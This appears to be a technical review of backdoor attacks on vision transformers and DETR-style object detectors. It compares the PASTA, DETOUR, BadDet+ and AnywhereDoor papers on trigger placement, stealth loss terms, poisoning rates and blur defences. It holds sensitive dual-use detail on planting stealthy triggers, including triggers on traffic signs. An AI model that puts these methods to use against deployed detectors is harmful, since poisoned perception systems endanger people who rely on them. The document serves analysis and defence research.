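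Instead of adding a patch, the attack in *Backdoor Attack Against Vision Transformers via Attention Gradient-Based Image Erosion* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) slightly darkens pixels across large parts of the picture. It needs only poisoned data, and it succeeded 95% to 97% of the time on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Yuan and colleagues kept the patch but made it fainter. When they limited the change to 4 of 255 brightness levels, the attack still succeeded 98% of the time when the trigger was in the same patch as in training. They did not report whether a trigger this faint works in other patches.

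### How far the effect spreads

In *PASTA*, Liu and colleagues trained networks with the trigger in one place and tested it everywhere else. They averaged the attack success rate over all n test positions:

average success over positions = (ASR₁ + ASR₂ + … + ASRₙ) / n

They call this the "trigger radiating effect". They also compared two ways to insert a trigger. Replacement overwrites the pixels of a patch, while addition slightly perturbs them and leaves the picture underneath visible.

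The test used a network with three convolutional layers that classified 32 × 32 pixel CIFAR-10 images. A 3 × 3 pixel trigger fits into such an image in 30 × 30 = 900 positions. The attack worked when the trigger was in its training position but failed when it was shifted by a few pixels, so the average success rate across positions was about 10%. With ten classes, a classifier would assign about 10% of ordinary test images to the target class anyway.

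The vision transformer classified ImageNet pictures as the trigger moved one patch at a time through 196 positions. When the trigger was in the centre during training, the average success rate across these positions was 79.76% for addition and 99.30% for replacement. The trigger worked less well in the four corner patches than elsewhere. An added trigger placed in the top left corner during training worked well only along that corner's row and column.

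Stronger triggers also spread more. Liu and colleagues measure strength by the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes. When they raised the norm of an added central trigger from 0.5 to 4, the average rose from 67.01% to 98.89%.

The comparison between the transformer and the convolutional network is not very even, because the two differed in size, training and images. The transformer's trigger also stayed on the grid, while the convolutional network's trigger moved pixel by pixel. Liu and colleagues removed some of these differences by repeating the test with ResNet-18 on ImageNet, and got averages of 5.04% and 7.52%. But they trained that network with the trigger in the top left corner, which is a poor position on the transformer as well, and they did not train a convolutional network with the trigger in several positions. Chan and colleagues had done so with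 convolutional detectors in *BadDet*, and random positions hardly worsened their results. A convolutional network can evidently learn a trigger in many positions if it appears in those positions in the training images.

### Varying the position in training

Liu and colleagues based PASTA's placement method on tests in which a faint trigger alternated between two patches, with one position per poisoned picture. Three pairs of patches nearer the centre improved the average by 10.37% over a single central position. A pair in opposite corners lowered it to 68.82%.

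The full method uses nine trigger positions: the central patch, the middle of each quarter of the image, and the four corners. The corners are included because a trigger trained elsewhere works badly there, but the model learns little about other patches from a picture with the trigger in a corner. The random draw therefore counts the four corners as one choice, so each inner position gets one sixth of the poisoned pictures and each corner gets one twenty-fourth.

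During training, the trigger appears in only nine of the 196 patch positions, and the method relies on its effect spreading to the rest. The method needs no access to the loss, so an attacker limited to data poisoning could in principle use it with a fixed trigger.

### The combined objective

The stealth terms do need training control. If θ stands for the model's weights and t for the trigger, the attack looks for the θ and t that minimise

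L_clean(θ) + L_backdoor(θ, t) + a · L_attention(θ, t) + b · L_pixel(t)

where a and b set how much the two kinds of stealth count. The terms do the following:

- L_clean and L_backdoor are the usual losses on clean and on triggered pictures, as in BadNets. The random draw decides where the trigger sits in each triggered picture.
- L_attention is the distance between the attention map of a triggered picture and the map of the same picture without the trigger, averaged over the poisoned pictures.
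- L_pixel is the distance between the two pictures themselves. Because the trigger is simply added to one patch, this is the L2 norm of the trigger.

Suppose an image has four patches and the model divides its attention among them as 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A BadViT-like trigger on the last patch might change this to 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. The distance between the two attention maps is √(0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.6²) = 0.71. If the trigger changes the map only to 0.38, 0.29, 0.20 and 0.13, the distance is 0.04. BadViT's loss favours the larger change, while PASTA's favours the smaller one.

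Liu and colleagues write that it remains unclear how a trigger can change the label when the model assigns it little attention. One possible explanation is that the trigger changes the patch's value vector while leaving the attention weights almost unchanged. Each token contributes its weight multiplied by its value vector, so the classification token would receive different content from that patch at about the usual weight.

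Minimising all four terms at once works poorly, according to Liu and colleagues, because each change to the weights alters what the best trigger is, and the reverse. Finding the trigger first and training afterwards has a similar problem, since the finished trigger would suit the attention maps of a model that no longer exists. PASTA therefore alternates, a few passes at a time:

- with the weights fixed, it adjusts the trigger to lower L_backdoor + a · L_attention + b · L_pixel;
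- with the trigger fixed, it adjusts the weights to lower L_clean + L_backdoor + a · L_attention.

Each step leaves out the term it can't affect. The attention term makes the trigger search use more memory, because the model must process every image with and without the trigger. On ImageNet, the whole procedure took about 23 hours on one graphics card for a very small vision transformer.

Weighting the stealth terms heavily also weakens the attack. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, attack success fell from 99.72% with low values of a and b to 10.80% with high ones, which is about chance. Clean accuracy stayed between 89% and 93%, so the classifier still worked on clean images when the backdoor failed.

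### Results on four datasets

The full method reached 99.13% average success over positions across four datasets. The next table compares it with three attacks whose visible triggers replace pixels. All figures are percentages, and the last four columns give average success over positions.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy without backdoor | Clean accuracy with PASTA | PASTA | BadViT | DBIA | BadNets |
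|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet subset | 96.80 | 96.00 | 98.87 | 100.00 | 13.51 | 14.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.07 | 97.59 | 99.97 | 100.00 | 34.12 | 14.54 |
| ImageNet | 77.34 | 73.38 | 97.70 | 99.83 | 2.33 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.65 | 90.95 | 99.99 | 99.84 | 51.27 | 11.24 |

BadViT does slightly better than PASTA on average, even though it has no special placement rule. A strong enough trigger works everywhere without one. PASTA does nearly as well with a trigger that is hard to see, which has a norm of 2.3 on ImageNet compared with 209 for BadViT's. Liu and colleagues used the visible version of BadViT here, so the table does not show how its faint variants would have done.

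The last two columns suggest that triggers don't automatically spread in transformers. The visible BadNets trigger, which fills exactly one patch, works 99.93% of the time on ImageNet in its training position but averages only 1.17% across positions. In the earlier test, a random pattern that replaced the central patch averaged 99.30%. Self-attention thus makes spreading possible, but whether it happens depends on the pattern, the training position or both.

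It is also uncertain how much of PASTA's result comes from placement. Stronger triggers spread further, and PASTA's final trigger on ImageNet has more than twice the norm of the faint one in the two-position tests, if both norms are on the same scale. Liu and colleagues tested different weights for the stealth terms but did not run the full attack without its placement rule.

On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell by 3.96 points, although the text of *PASTA* gives 2.96 as the largest drop on any dataset. A user who knew the model's normal accuracy might notice a drop of either size. The attack also worked on four other vision transformers, all classifiers, with averages above 99%.

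PASTA scored better than the six attacks it was compared with on every measure of visual stealth and on 11 of 16 measures of attention stealth. On ImageNet, its trigger moved the attention map by 0.37, compared with 8.89 for BadViT. On CIFAR-10, however, the plain BadNets patch moved the map less than PASTA did (0.62 against 1.10). The visual measures are computed from the images, and no one tested whether people could spot the trigger.

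### A blur removes most of the trigger

Liu and colleagues also found a simple defence against their own attack, which is to blur the image with a Gaussian filter. The filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. On the ImageNet subset, a 5 by 5 pixel filter cut the success of a single trigger from 100% to about 1% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.2 points. A 3 by 3 filter cut success only to 48%.

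The blur works because the trigger consists of small changes to individual pixels. Where one pixel becomes slightly brighter and the next slightly darker, averaging cancels most of the difference but preserves the outline of a dog or a car. Blurring is less reliable on CIFAR-10, where a single trigger still succeeded 23% of the time after the stronger filter. With ten copies of the trigger in one picture, the success rate was 72% on CIFAR-10 and 4% on the ImageNet subset.

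This matters for any use in the physical world, because a slightly out-of-focus camera also averages neighbouring pixels. Liu and colleagues tested PASTA only on image files.

### The proposal for DETR

In one paragraph of an appendix, Liu and colleagues say that extending PASTA to detectors is feasible, and they give two reasons, both about DETR. Its "transformer backbone closely related to ViTs" should let the placement method transfer and reach a high average success across positions. DETR also learns end to end by minimising a loss, so an attacker could add the stealth terms to that loss.

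*PASTA* states that existing attacks on detectors rely on visible triggers, citing only *BadDet*, and that a visible trigger contradicts its aim of stealth in both pixels and attention. It therefore proposes a version with a visible trigger as future work. It does not test any detectors.

The first reason applies only loosely to DETR, because its backbone is convolutional and there is no single token for a trigger to fill. It applies better to RF-DETR, which has a vision-transformer backbone, but the BadNets result shows that even a vision transformer doesn't guarantee that a trigger will spread. Liu and colleagues test this on DETR itself in *DETOUR*.

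The second reason would apply to almost any detector, because Faster R-CNN and YOLO also learn by minimizing a loss. Adding a term to the loss is easy, but DETR's loss depends on bipartite matching, and a trigger that changes the predictions can also change the matching.

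## Does a trigger work anywhere in the image on a DETR-style detector?

Whether PASTA's placement method carries over to DETR depends first on the convolutional backbone, which processes the image before the transformer does.

A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so if a trigger moves 32 pixels to the right (one full stride), the backbone should compute nearly the same features one cell further right. If the trigger moves 10 pixels, it lines up differently with the cells and the features change, but only gradually, because neighbouring cells draw on almost the same part of the image. A trigger in a corner produces somewhat different features from the same trigger in the middle, because the network pads the edges of the image with zeros. The encoder then adds a position encoding to every cell, which the model can also use to distinguish a trigger in the corner from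 one elsewhere.

Moving the trigger slightly should therefore do little to weaken the attack, while the effect of moving it far depends on the training images. If the trigger is always in the top left corner during training, the model can learn to react to it anywhere or only in that corner, since both fit the training data equally well.

### Training in one corner

In *DETOUR*, Liu and colleagues tested whether a trigger works anywhere in the image, using a DETR with a ResNet-18 backbone and VOC 2012 images of 640 × 640 pixels. They pasted a random pattern over the top left corner of the poisoned training images and relabelled every object in them as "person". They then moved the trigger across the test images in steps of 50 pixels, giving a 12 × 12 grid of 144 positions.

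A trigger 50 pixels wide succeeded 5.9% of the time on average over these positions, and smaller triggers did slightly worse. In the corner, a trigger of this size worked 87% of the time. The average would be about the same if ten of the 144 positions worked as well as the corner and the rest never worked. Poor alignment with the cells can't explain the failures, because moving the trigger in steps of 50 pixels gives it many different alignments with the 32-pixel grid.

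The result is similar to the averages of 5.04% and 7.52% that *PASTA* reports for a convolutional classifier trained with a trigger in the corner, although the paper doesn't make clear how much of the image those averages cover. Adding a transformer after the backbone did not, by itself, make the trigger work across the image.

The trigger did much better close to the corner. When Liu and colleagues moved it in steps of 2, 3 and 4 pixels, it succeeded about 83% of the time at each step size. They conclude that DETR allows "location-agnostic" activation, but they tested only a small area. The text of *DETOUR* gives this area as 80 pixels square, while a figure caption gives it as 30 pixels square. Both may be right, since a 50-pixel trigger can move at most 30 pixels within an 80-pixel square. In that case, the trigger never moved by a full cell, and the test covered about 0.3% of the positions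 where it would fit in the image.

Another inconsistency is that an earlier passage gives an average of only 51.3% for a 50-pixel trigger in an 80-pixel square, but the caption for that test lists trigger sizes only up to 40 pixels. The 51.3% may be for the 40-pixel trigger. The results near the corner still show that an attacker does not need to align the trigger exactly with DETR's cells, but they provide little evidence about whether a trigger works in the rest of the image.

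### Training in two places

Liu and colleagues next trained detectors with the trigger in one of two positions in each poisoned image. They tried four pairs of positions, three of which included the top left corner. The average over the whole image rose from 5.9% to between 17.4% and 47.43%, depending on the pair. They call this a synergistic effect between the two positions.

Some of the gain comes from geometry, because a trigger in a corner has neighbouring positions on only two sides, while one further in has them on all four. Suppose the trigger works 87% of the time within 100 pixels of a training position, measured along each axis, and never beyond that. For the corner, this rule covers a 3 × 3 block of test positions and predicts an average success rate of 5.4%, close to the measured 5.9%. For the four pairs of training positions, it covers 13 to 41 test positions and predicts averages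 of 8% to 25%. The measured averages are about twice those predictions, so training in two places seems to widen the area where the trigger works.

When the two training positions were far apart, the trigger worked less well in places far from both.

### Training with many positions, sizes and views

In the full DETOUR attack, the trigger is a mug photographed from several angles, and the attacker pastes these photographs into the training images at random sizes and positions. Liu and colleagues compared this with a BadNets-style patch that stayed in the top left corner during training, using a DETR with the larger ResNet-50 backbone. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for triggers 50 pixels wide.

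| Attacker's goal | Fixed patch, in the corner | Fixed patch, average over positions | DETOUR, in the corner | DETOUR, average over positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every object becomes a person | 85.23 | 4.45 | 84.72 | 82.60 |
| Every object gets the next class in the list | 84.77 | 7.25 | 83.05 | 79.07 |
| One class disappears | 99.55 | 9.72 | 99.78 | 99.41 |
| All objects disappear | 96.66 | 16.15 | 97.69 | 90.57 |
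| False objects of one class appear | 100.00 | 27.40 | 100.00 | 99.60 |
| False objects of any class appear | 100.00 | 58.25 | 99.74 | 96.85 |
| Mean | 94.37 | 20.54 | 94.16 | 91.35 |

With triggers 70 pixels wide, the mean over positions was 87.35% for DETOUR and 19.41% for the fixed patch.

The two attacks worked equally well with the trigger in the corner. DETOUR did better only when the trigger was moved, which suggests that varied placement in training is the main reason for its advantage. But DETOUR also uses a different trigger and varies its size and viewing angle, and Liu and colleagues did not test these changes one at a time. They varied only the target class separately. The average over positions was 86.80% with "bottle" in place of "person", and 86.07% with "motorbike".

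When moved away from its corner, the fixed patch was best at creating false objects and worst at changing classes. One likely reason is that false objects appear around the trigger itself, so the detector only has to recognise the trigger and respond nearby. To change classes, a trigger in one place must affect objects all over the image. The success measure may also have raised the score for false objects. For false objects of any class, an image counts as a success if the detector draws even one box that doesn't match a real object. Clean detectors sometimes do this too, and *DETOUR* gives no rate for one, so part of the 58.25% may come from ordinary mistakes.

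DETOUR usually reduced clean accuracy only slightly. The exception was the detector trained to create false objects of any class, whose clean mAP fell from 53.75 to 44.82. A user who knew the normal score would probably notice the drop.

Liu and colleagues report no test in which a camera filmed a scene with the mug in it, although they present DETOUR as a practical attack on real cameras. They photographed the mug separately and pasted it into existing pictures. *DETOUR* defines the trigger as filling a whole rectangle, so the detector may have learned partly from the rectangle's edges, which a mug on a table would not have.

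### Which dataset was it?

Liu and colleagues say that they ran these main experiments on COCO, but several details of the paper fit VOC better.

Their clean DETR scores 53.75 mAP. On COCO, the original DETR scored 42.0 with the same backbone and much longer training, and even the newer DINO that Dunnett and colleagues used scored 50.4. In *AnywhereDoor*, Lu and colleagues also trained a clean DETR on both datasets, and it scored 25.2 on COCO and 63.9 on VOC.

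The class names also suggest that *DETOUR* used VOC rather than COCO. The paper refers to "aeroplane" and "motorbike", as VOC does, while COCO calls these classes "airplane" and "motorcycle". It also counts 12,608 people in its dataset, which would be only one person for every nine of COCO's 118,000 training images. It reports that one pass through the training data took about 77 seconds, which on COCO would have required a single graphics card to process about 1,500 images per second.

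The main results therefore probably come from VOC, which has far fewer classes. This doesn't undermine the comparison between the fixed patch and DETOUR, as long as both used the same data, but it makes the 91.35% a less certain forecast for COCO. When Lu and colleagues attacked DETR, making one chosen class disappear worked 91.1% of the time on VOC but only 55.5% on COCO. Making all objects disappear worked almost equally well on both (96.6% and 94.9%).

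One of the clean scores also looks wrong. After the attack that moves every object to the next class, the backdoored detector has a higher mAP than the clean one when averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 (56.94 against 53.75), but a lower mAP at both single thresholds in the table, 0.5 and 0.75. This is possible if it scores unusually well at other thresholds, but a mistake in the table seems more likely.

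### How DETR compares with the classifiers

On the vision transformer in *PASTA*, a trigger that replaced the central patch during training averaged 99.30% over all positions, and a faint added trigger averaged 79.76%. On DETR, a trigger placed in the corner during training averaged 5.9%. The training position may explain part of this large gap, because the corner was a poor training position on the vision transformer too, and Liu and colleagues did not test a single central position on DETR.

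The results for two positions are more informative because one of the four pairs had both positions away from the corners. Even the best pair reached only 47.43% on DETR, well below the vision transformer's result with one faint trigger in the centre. A trigger's effect therefore probably spreads less on DETR. However, the triggers differed in size and strength. The vision transformer's trigger also always moved by whole patches, while DETR's moved by steps that did not match its cells.

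Plain fixed patches failed to work across the whole image on both image classifiers and DETR. In *PASTA*, the BadNets patch had an average success rate between 1.17% and 14.54% across four datasets. On DETR, the fixed patch averaged 4.45% when the goal was to make the detector label every object as a person, the goal closest to ordinary classification.

The full attacks also differ greatly in how much training data they change. PASTA poisoned 1% of the images for ImageNet and 2% for the other datasets, while DETOUR poisoned 30% for misclassification and 70% for disappearance. DETOUR's 91.35% is lower than PASTA's 99.13% even though the attacker changed many more images. Someone who contributes a few pictures to a public dataset could not poison 30% of it, but a firm hired to train the detector could, and Liu and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind. Their attack did not require changing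 DETR's loss, so a supplier of the whole training set could in principle carry it out by poisoning the data alone.

### Moving the trigger on a traffic sign

Dunnett and colleagues, a separate group from the one behind DETOUR, tested trigger positions on DINO and three convolutional detectors. They put a blue square on traffic signs to make the detector report the wrong kind of sign. In the "fixed" setting, the square was high on the sign, low on it, or in both places, and the results are averaged over these three cases. In the "random" setting, it could be anywhere within the sign's bounding box. BadDet only poisons the data, while BadDet+ also changes the training loss. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

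| Detector | BadDet, fixed | BadDet, random | BadDet+, fixed | BadDet+, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.25 | 84.90 | 96.41 | 93.13 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.74 | 93.96 | 97.77 | 97.04 |
| YOLOv5 | 96.57 | 93.25 | 91.97 | 87.04 |
| DINO | 94.05 | 83.39 | 95.74 | 90.43 |

Random placement weakened both attacks on every detector, and DINO lost the most each time. Its success rate fell by 10.7 points for BadDet and 5.3 points for BadDet+. If self-attention made a trigger's position unimportant, one would expect DINO to lose less than the convolutional detectors. (When the goal was to make signs disappear by deleting their annotations, DINO lost less than FCOS and YOLOv5, so the effect of position may depend on the goal. On Faster R-CNN, that attack hardly worked in either setting.)

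DINO kept the correct label on more signs when the trigger was placed randomly than when its position was fixed. The true detection rate rose from 5.8% to 14.4% for BadDet and from 2.0% to 5.4% for BadDet+. Accuracy on clean images was also lower with random placement. On the traffic signs, DINO scored 59.3 mAP without a backdoor, 58.1 with BadDet and fixed placement, and 54.1 with BadDet and random placement.

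Dunnett and colleagues trained a separate model for each setting, so these tests do not show what happens when a trigger moves after training. Part of the difference may also come from the fixed setting that used two squares at once. Even a "fixed" trigger was fixed only relative to the sign, and its place in the image changed because signs appear in different parts of different photographs. DINO could therefore learn a trigger that works in many parts of the image, as long as it is on the object. This matters more to someone who wants to put a sticker on a sign than whether a trigger works on empty background.

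Dunnett and colleagues also used photographs of real signs with physical triggers on them. On DINO, BadDet succeeded 79.8% of the time after training with fixed trigger positions and 75.2% after training with random ones. For BadDet+, the rates were 81.5% and 80.8%. Unlike DETOUR's tests with pasted images, these results are evidence that a backdoored DETR-style detector can respond to a physical trigger captured by a camera.

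They also give a theoretical reason why random placement should work. If a backbone responds nearly the same way to a pattern wherever it appears, and the training images show the trigger in many places, the model should learn a response that depends little on position. Both conditions matter. The corner tests on DETR used a convolutional backbone, which at least roughly meets the first condition, but they did not meet the second.

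### Covering the whole image

AnywhereDoor repeats a small, faint pattern across the whole image, rather than placing one small trigger anywhere in it as the name suggests. Lu and colleagues tiled the pattern because some detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, examine separate regions of the image and could cut a single large pattern into pieces. With tiling, almost any region contains complete copies.

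The attack worked well on DETR, but it tiled the trigger across the whole image, so the result does not show that a local trigger would work in every position. Lu and colleagues tested the attack without tiling only on Faster R-CNN, where the attacks on chosen classes became much weaker. DETR does not cut out regions as Faster R-CNN does, so it may need tiling less. Tiling also requires the attacker to edit the whole image before the detector processes it, which isn't possible with a physical trigger such as a sticker or a mug.

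### How much of PASTA's placement method transfers

Varying the trigger's position during training, as PASTA does, works on DETR-style detectors, and it also works on convolutional ones. In traffic-sign tests by Dunnett and colleagues, the convolutional detectors learned triggers in random positions, and their attack success rates fell less than DINO's when the goal was to change the class.

PASTA also relies on the trigger working well beyond its nine training positions, and there is much less evidence for this on DETR. DETOUR draws its training positions from a range across the image, so its high average mostly shows that the trigger works at positions similar to those used in training. Liu and colleagues did not try PASTA's nine positions on DETR. The gains from two positions make it plausible that nine would cover much of the image, but the trigger would probably need to be stronger than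 PASTA's, because faint added triggers on DETR came with a large loss of accuracy on clean images.

*DETOUR* reports no tests on RF-DETR, whose backbone is closer to the classifiers in *PASTA*.

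## Can an attack or stealth term be added to a DETR-style detector's training loss?

*PASTA* also proposes that an attacker could add the stealth terms of Liu and colleagues to DETR's training loss. Dunnett and colleagues added a term to DINO's loss to strengthen a backdoor rather than hide it, and it worked. A term that hides a trigger's effect on attention is harder to define for a detector than for a classifier.

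### A penalty on the correct class

BadDet's triggers often made a detector report a false class without dropping the true one, and Dunnett and colleagues designed BadDet+ to prevent this. During training, the attacker knows which objects carry the trigger and what their true classes are. BadDet+ adds a penalty for every prediction whose box overlaps such an object by more than a chosen IoU:

penalty = −log(1 − σ(z − τ))

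Here z is the prediction's raw score for the object's true class, τ is a threshold, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The full loss is the detector's ordinary loss plus a weight times the sum of these penalties.

Suppose a stop sign carries the trigger and τ is 0, which corresponds to a probability of 50%. A prediction with a well-placed box and a raw score of 2 for "stop sign" (a probability of 88%) gets a penalty of 2.13. If the raw score is −3 (5%), the penalty is 0.05. A prediction for a car elsewhere in the scene gets no penalty. The penalty is almost flat for low scores and rises almost linearly for high ones, so training strongly lowers the scores of confident, correct detections of the sign.

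Dunnett and colleagues call this a log-barrier penalty, but a barrier normally becomes infinite at a fixed limit. This curve bends gently at the threshold, and its slope never exceeds 1. With τ at 0, the formula is −log(1 − p), the standard loss for teaching a network that a class is absent. The ordinary loss already contains a similar penalty, because the altered annotations no longer label the sign as a stop sign. BadDet+ in effect applies that penalty a second time, with a weight that the attacker chooses.

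The repetition matters more in some detectors than in others. DINO and FCOS use focal loss, which shrinks the loss for predictions that are already nearly right, so the pressure against the old class fades before that class is fully suppressed. YOLOv5's loss has no such reduction, and adding the penalty made the misclassification attack slightly weaker on traffic signs. ASR fell from 96.6% to 92.0%, and TDR rose from 3.1% to 7.5%, so more signs kept their correct label. Dunnett and colleagues suggest that the penalty only duplicates what YOLOv5's loss already does and pushes its scores to extremes.

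Adding the penalty to DINO does not require changing the bipartite matching. The penalty depends on how much an object query's box overlaps the annotated object, so it applies whether or not the matching assigned that query to the object. Computing it adds only about two minutes to each pass through COCO.

The formula above suits detectors that score each class separately, as DINO does. In Faster R-CNN the class probabilities sum to 1, so Dunnett and colleagues replace z with the logarithm of the odds, which is 2.2 for a probability of 90%. The original DETR's class probabilities also sum to 1, with "no object" counted as a class, so it would presumably need this second version. BadDet+ reports results for DINO but not for the original DETR.

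### A vanished object as a wrong label

The penalty lowers the score of the true class, but the annotation determines what replaces it. If the attacker has changed the label from "stop sign" to "speed limit", the ordinary loss raises the score for "speed limit". If the attacker has deleted the object's annotation, the ordinary loss doesn't raise the score for any class.

Faster R-CNN and the original DETR label an empty box with an explicit class ("background" or "no object"), while DINO gives every real class a low score. In both cases, making a stop sign disappear amounts to misclassifying it as background, so Dunnett and colleagues can use the same penalty for disappearance and misclassification attacks.

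They also give a theoretical argument that the penalty should leave clean images almost unaffected. They assume that training changes only a linear final layer, leaving the detector's features fixed, and that the trigger's features are uncorrelated with those of ordinary objects. In real training the features change too, so the argument makes this outcome plausible but does not guarantee it. The results for DINO are less favourable to the attacker than the theory predicts.

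### What the penalty did on COCO

In the COCO tests, Dunnett and colleagues placed the trigger, a blue square, in the centre of one object's box at a time and checked what the detector reported there. The table gives their results for BadDet+, with all mAP scores measured on clean images.

| Detector | mAP without backdoor | Disappearance, ASR (%) | Disappearance, mAP | Misclassification, ASR (%) | Misclassification, TDR (%) | Misclassification, mAP |
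|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 39.2 | 96.95 | 37.99 | 99.28 | 2.78 | 38.19 |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.0 | 98.46 | 36.07 | 99.45 | 3.18 | 36.22 |
| DINO | 50.4 | 97.60 | 44.43 | 97.27 | 1.54 | 44.69 |

BadDet already had a misclassification ASR above 99% on all three detectors, so the improvement is in the TDR. On DINO, the TDR was 1.54%, compared with 58.34% for BadDet.

With the penalty, DINO's clean mAP fell by 6.0 points for disappearance and 5.7 for misclassification, compared with 0.8 to 1.2 points for FCOS and Faster R-CNN. The penalty may not be the main cause, since DINO also lost 4.3 points under BadDet, which has no penalty.

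The penalty's effect is hard to isolate because the attacks differed in other ways. BadDet+ altered half of the training images, more than BadDet did. It also started from a trained clean detector, which the description of the COCO experiments does not mention for the other attacks. Dunnett and colleagues report no COCO run that removes only the penalty from BadDet+. In their traffic sign tests, poisoning more images brought BadDet's TDR down close to that of BadDet+ on DINO, but not on FCOS or Faster R-CNN. Some of the fall from 58.34% to 1.54% may therefore come from the larger share of poisoned images.

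### Using the loss to shape the trigger

An attacker can also use the loss to search for a better trigger, as PASTA does on classifiers. Raj and Arora (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, did this with Grounding DINO, a relative of DINO that detects whatever objects a text prompt names. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained the pixels of a visible patch along with a small set of extra vectors that feed into the model's image and text parts. Their loss is the detector's ordinary loss on clean images plus the same loss on triggered images, multiplied by a weight.

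The patch was a tenth as wide and a tenth as high as the object's box. On six small datasets, it caused the detector to label between 75% and 100% of triggered objects as the attacker's class. On a vehicle dataset, the rate was 79%, compared with 48% for an attack with a plain checkerboard. Clean accuracy on that dataset rose from 61.5 to 64.9 mAP because the extra vectors also adapted the model to its new task. A user would see an improvement and have less reason to look for a backdoor.

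*AnywhereDoor* likewise trains a trigger generator together with the detector, including DETR, using only the ordinary detection loss. A trigger can therefore be learned through a loss that involves bipartite matching. Neither attack includes a term for attention stealth like PASTA's.

### DINO loses objects without the penalty

The penalty is hardly necessary for disappearance attacks on DINO. When Dunnett and colleagues deleted the annotation lines of triggered objects without changing the loss, 97.43% of triggered objects vanished from DINO's detections, compared with 35.13% for FCOS and 39.65% for Faster R-CNN. The next table compares the two methods on DINO. The photographs show real signs with physical triggers, and the detectors tested on them were trained on traffic signs.

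| Test on DINO | Deletion only, ASR (%) | BadDet+, ASR (%) | Deletion only, clean mAP | BadDet+, clean mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 97.43 | 97.60 | 38.01 | 44.43 |
| Traffic signs, fixed position | 94.40 | 97.75 | 56.29 | 53.19 |
| Traffic signs, random position | 87.22 | 92.31 | 56.01 | 54.32 |
| Photographs, trained with fixed positions | 70.28 | 85.16 | – | – |
| Photographs, trained with random positions | 71.69 | 76.75 | – | – |

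The penalty helped most on the photographs, where it raised the success rate by 15 points after training with fixed positions. With the penalty, clean accuracy was 6.4 points higher on COCO but two to three points lower on traffic signs.

Raj and Arora found that a high disappearance rate can also be misleading. One of the methods they compared with their own reached a 100% disappearance rate on the vehicles dataset, yet the average precision for the attacked class was 78.57 with and without the trigger, so the trigger apparently had no effect. They explain that a detector can suppress a class whether or not the trigger is present. Average precision may not reveal this, because it depends on how the boxes rank against one another. If a detector gave every bus a confidence of 0.4, it could still rank them perfectly, but a test that requires a confidence above 0.5 would count them all as vanished.

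Something similar could have inflated the 97.43% on COCO, where the deletion attack lowered DINO's clean mAP by more than 12 points. Dunnett and colleagues' results table omits the share of objects that the same detector misses without a trigger. *DETOUR* has better evidence that the trigger itself hides objects from the original DETR. With the ordinary loss, the fixed patch that Liu and colleagues tested hid all objects 97% of the time in its training position but only 16% of the time on average across the image. A detector that suppressed objects regardless of the trigger would have had a high rate wherever the patch was placed.

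### Does one-to-one matching explain the difference?

Dunnett and colleagues use one-to-one matching to explain why DINO drops old labels easily in some misclassification tests. For disappearance, they instead argue that deleting an object adds only a few "background" predictions to the many a detector already makes, which dilutes the training signal. By that reasoning, disappearance should be hard on every detector, so DINO's 97.43% remains unexplained.

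Focal loss weakens the dilution argument. Suppose the attacker deletes a pedestrian's annotation, and one of DINO's 900 queries still gives "person" a probability of 90% while the other 899 give it 1%. With the usual exponent of 2, focal loss multiplies each query's term by the square of its probability. The confident query then contributes 0.9² × −log(0.1) = 1.87 to the loss, and the other 899 together contribute about 0.0009, so the signal from the deleted pedestrian is hardly diluted. But FCOS also uses focal loss, and deletion hid only 35% of objects from it, so focal loss can't explain the difference between DINO and FCOS.

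Matching may still matter because it affects how many predictions the trigger has to suppress to make an object vanish. FCOS trains many neighbouring predictions to find the same object and removes the duplicates afterwards, so the trigger has to suppress all of them. If there were ten, and the trigger suppressed each one independently 90% of the time, it would suppress all ten in only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of cases. DINO learns to produce one confident prediction per object, so the trigger usually has to suppress only one. This explanation is conjecture, and the numbers are only an illustration, since neighbouring predictions share most of their input and wouldn't fail independently.

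The published results fit this idea only in part:

- Sparse R-CNN, which also matches one prediction to each object, lost the most mAP of the three detectors that Luo and colleagues attacked. But mAP is a poor measure of disappearance.
- On YOLOv5, which Dunnett and colleagues also describe as one-to-one, deletion hid 65% of signs with the trigger in a fixed position and only 17% with random positions. This would count against the idea, except that YOLOv5's standard training code can assign one object to several neighbouring grid cells.
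- The attack of Cheng and colleagues leaves the annotations unchanged. When Dunnett and colleagues repeated it with training patches of a fixed size, about as many objects vanished on DINO (32%) as on FCOS (33%). With patches of random sizes, DINO lost many more (80% against 55%). DINO can therefore be easier to blind even when every annotation is correct, though not in every version of the attack.
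- Lu and colleagues made nearly all objects vanish on COCO without a penalty on Faster R-CNN (97.1%) and YOLOv3 (96.5%) as well as on DETR (94.9%).

The last result shows that objects can be made to disappear without one-to-one matching. However, AnywhereDoor's trigger covers the whole image, so it can affect every overlapping prediction at once, while a small square on one object may not. DINO also differs from FCOS in its encoder and much of its training, and none of these experiments changes only the matching rule.

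### Which attention would a stealth term compare?

The pixel term, one of PASTA's two stealth terms, measures only how much the trigger changes the image, so its definition carries over unchanged to a detector. Lu and colleagues applied a stricter version of this idea when they trained DETR, by setting a fixed limit on how much the trigger could change any pixel.

The attention term compares the attention maps of the clean and triggered images. This is simple in a vision transformer that classifies images, because both images give the same number of tokens in the same order and the model computes its one answer from one classification token. The result still depends on the trigger's position. On CIFAR-10, PASTA's trigger gave a distance of 1.10 in the top left patch, 0.52 in the centre and 0.21 in the bottom right.

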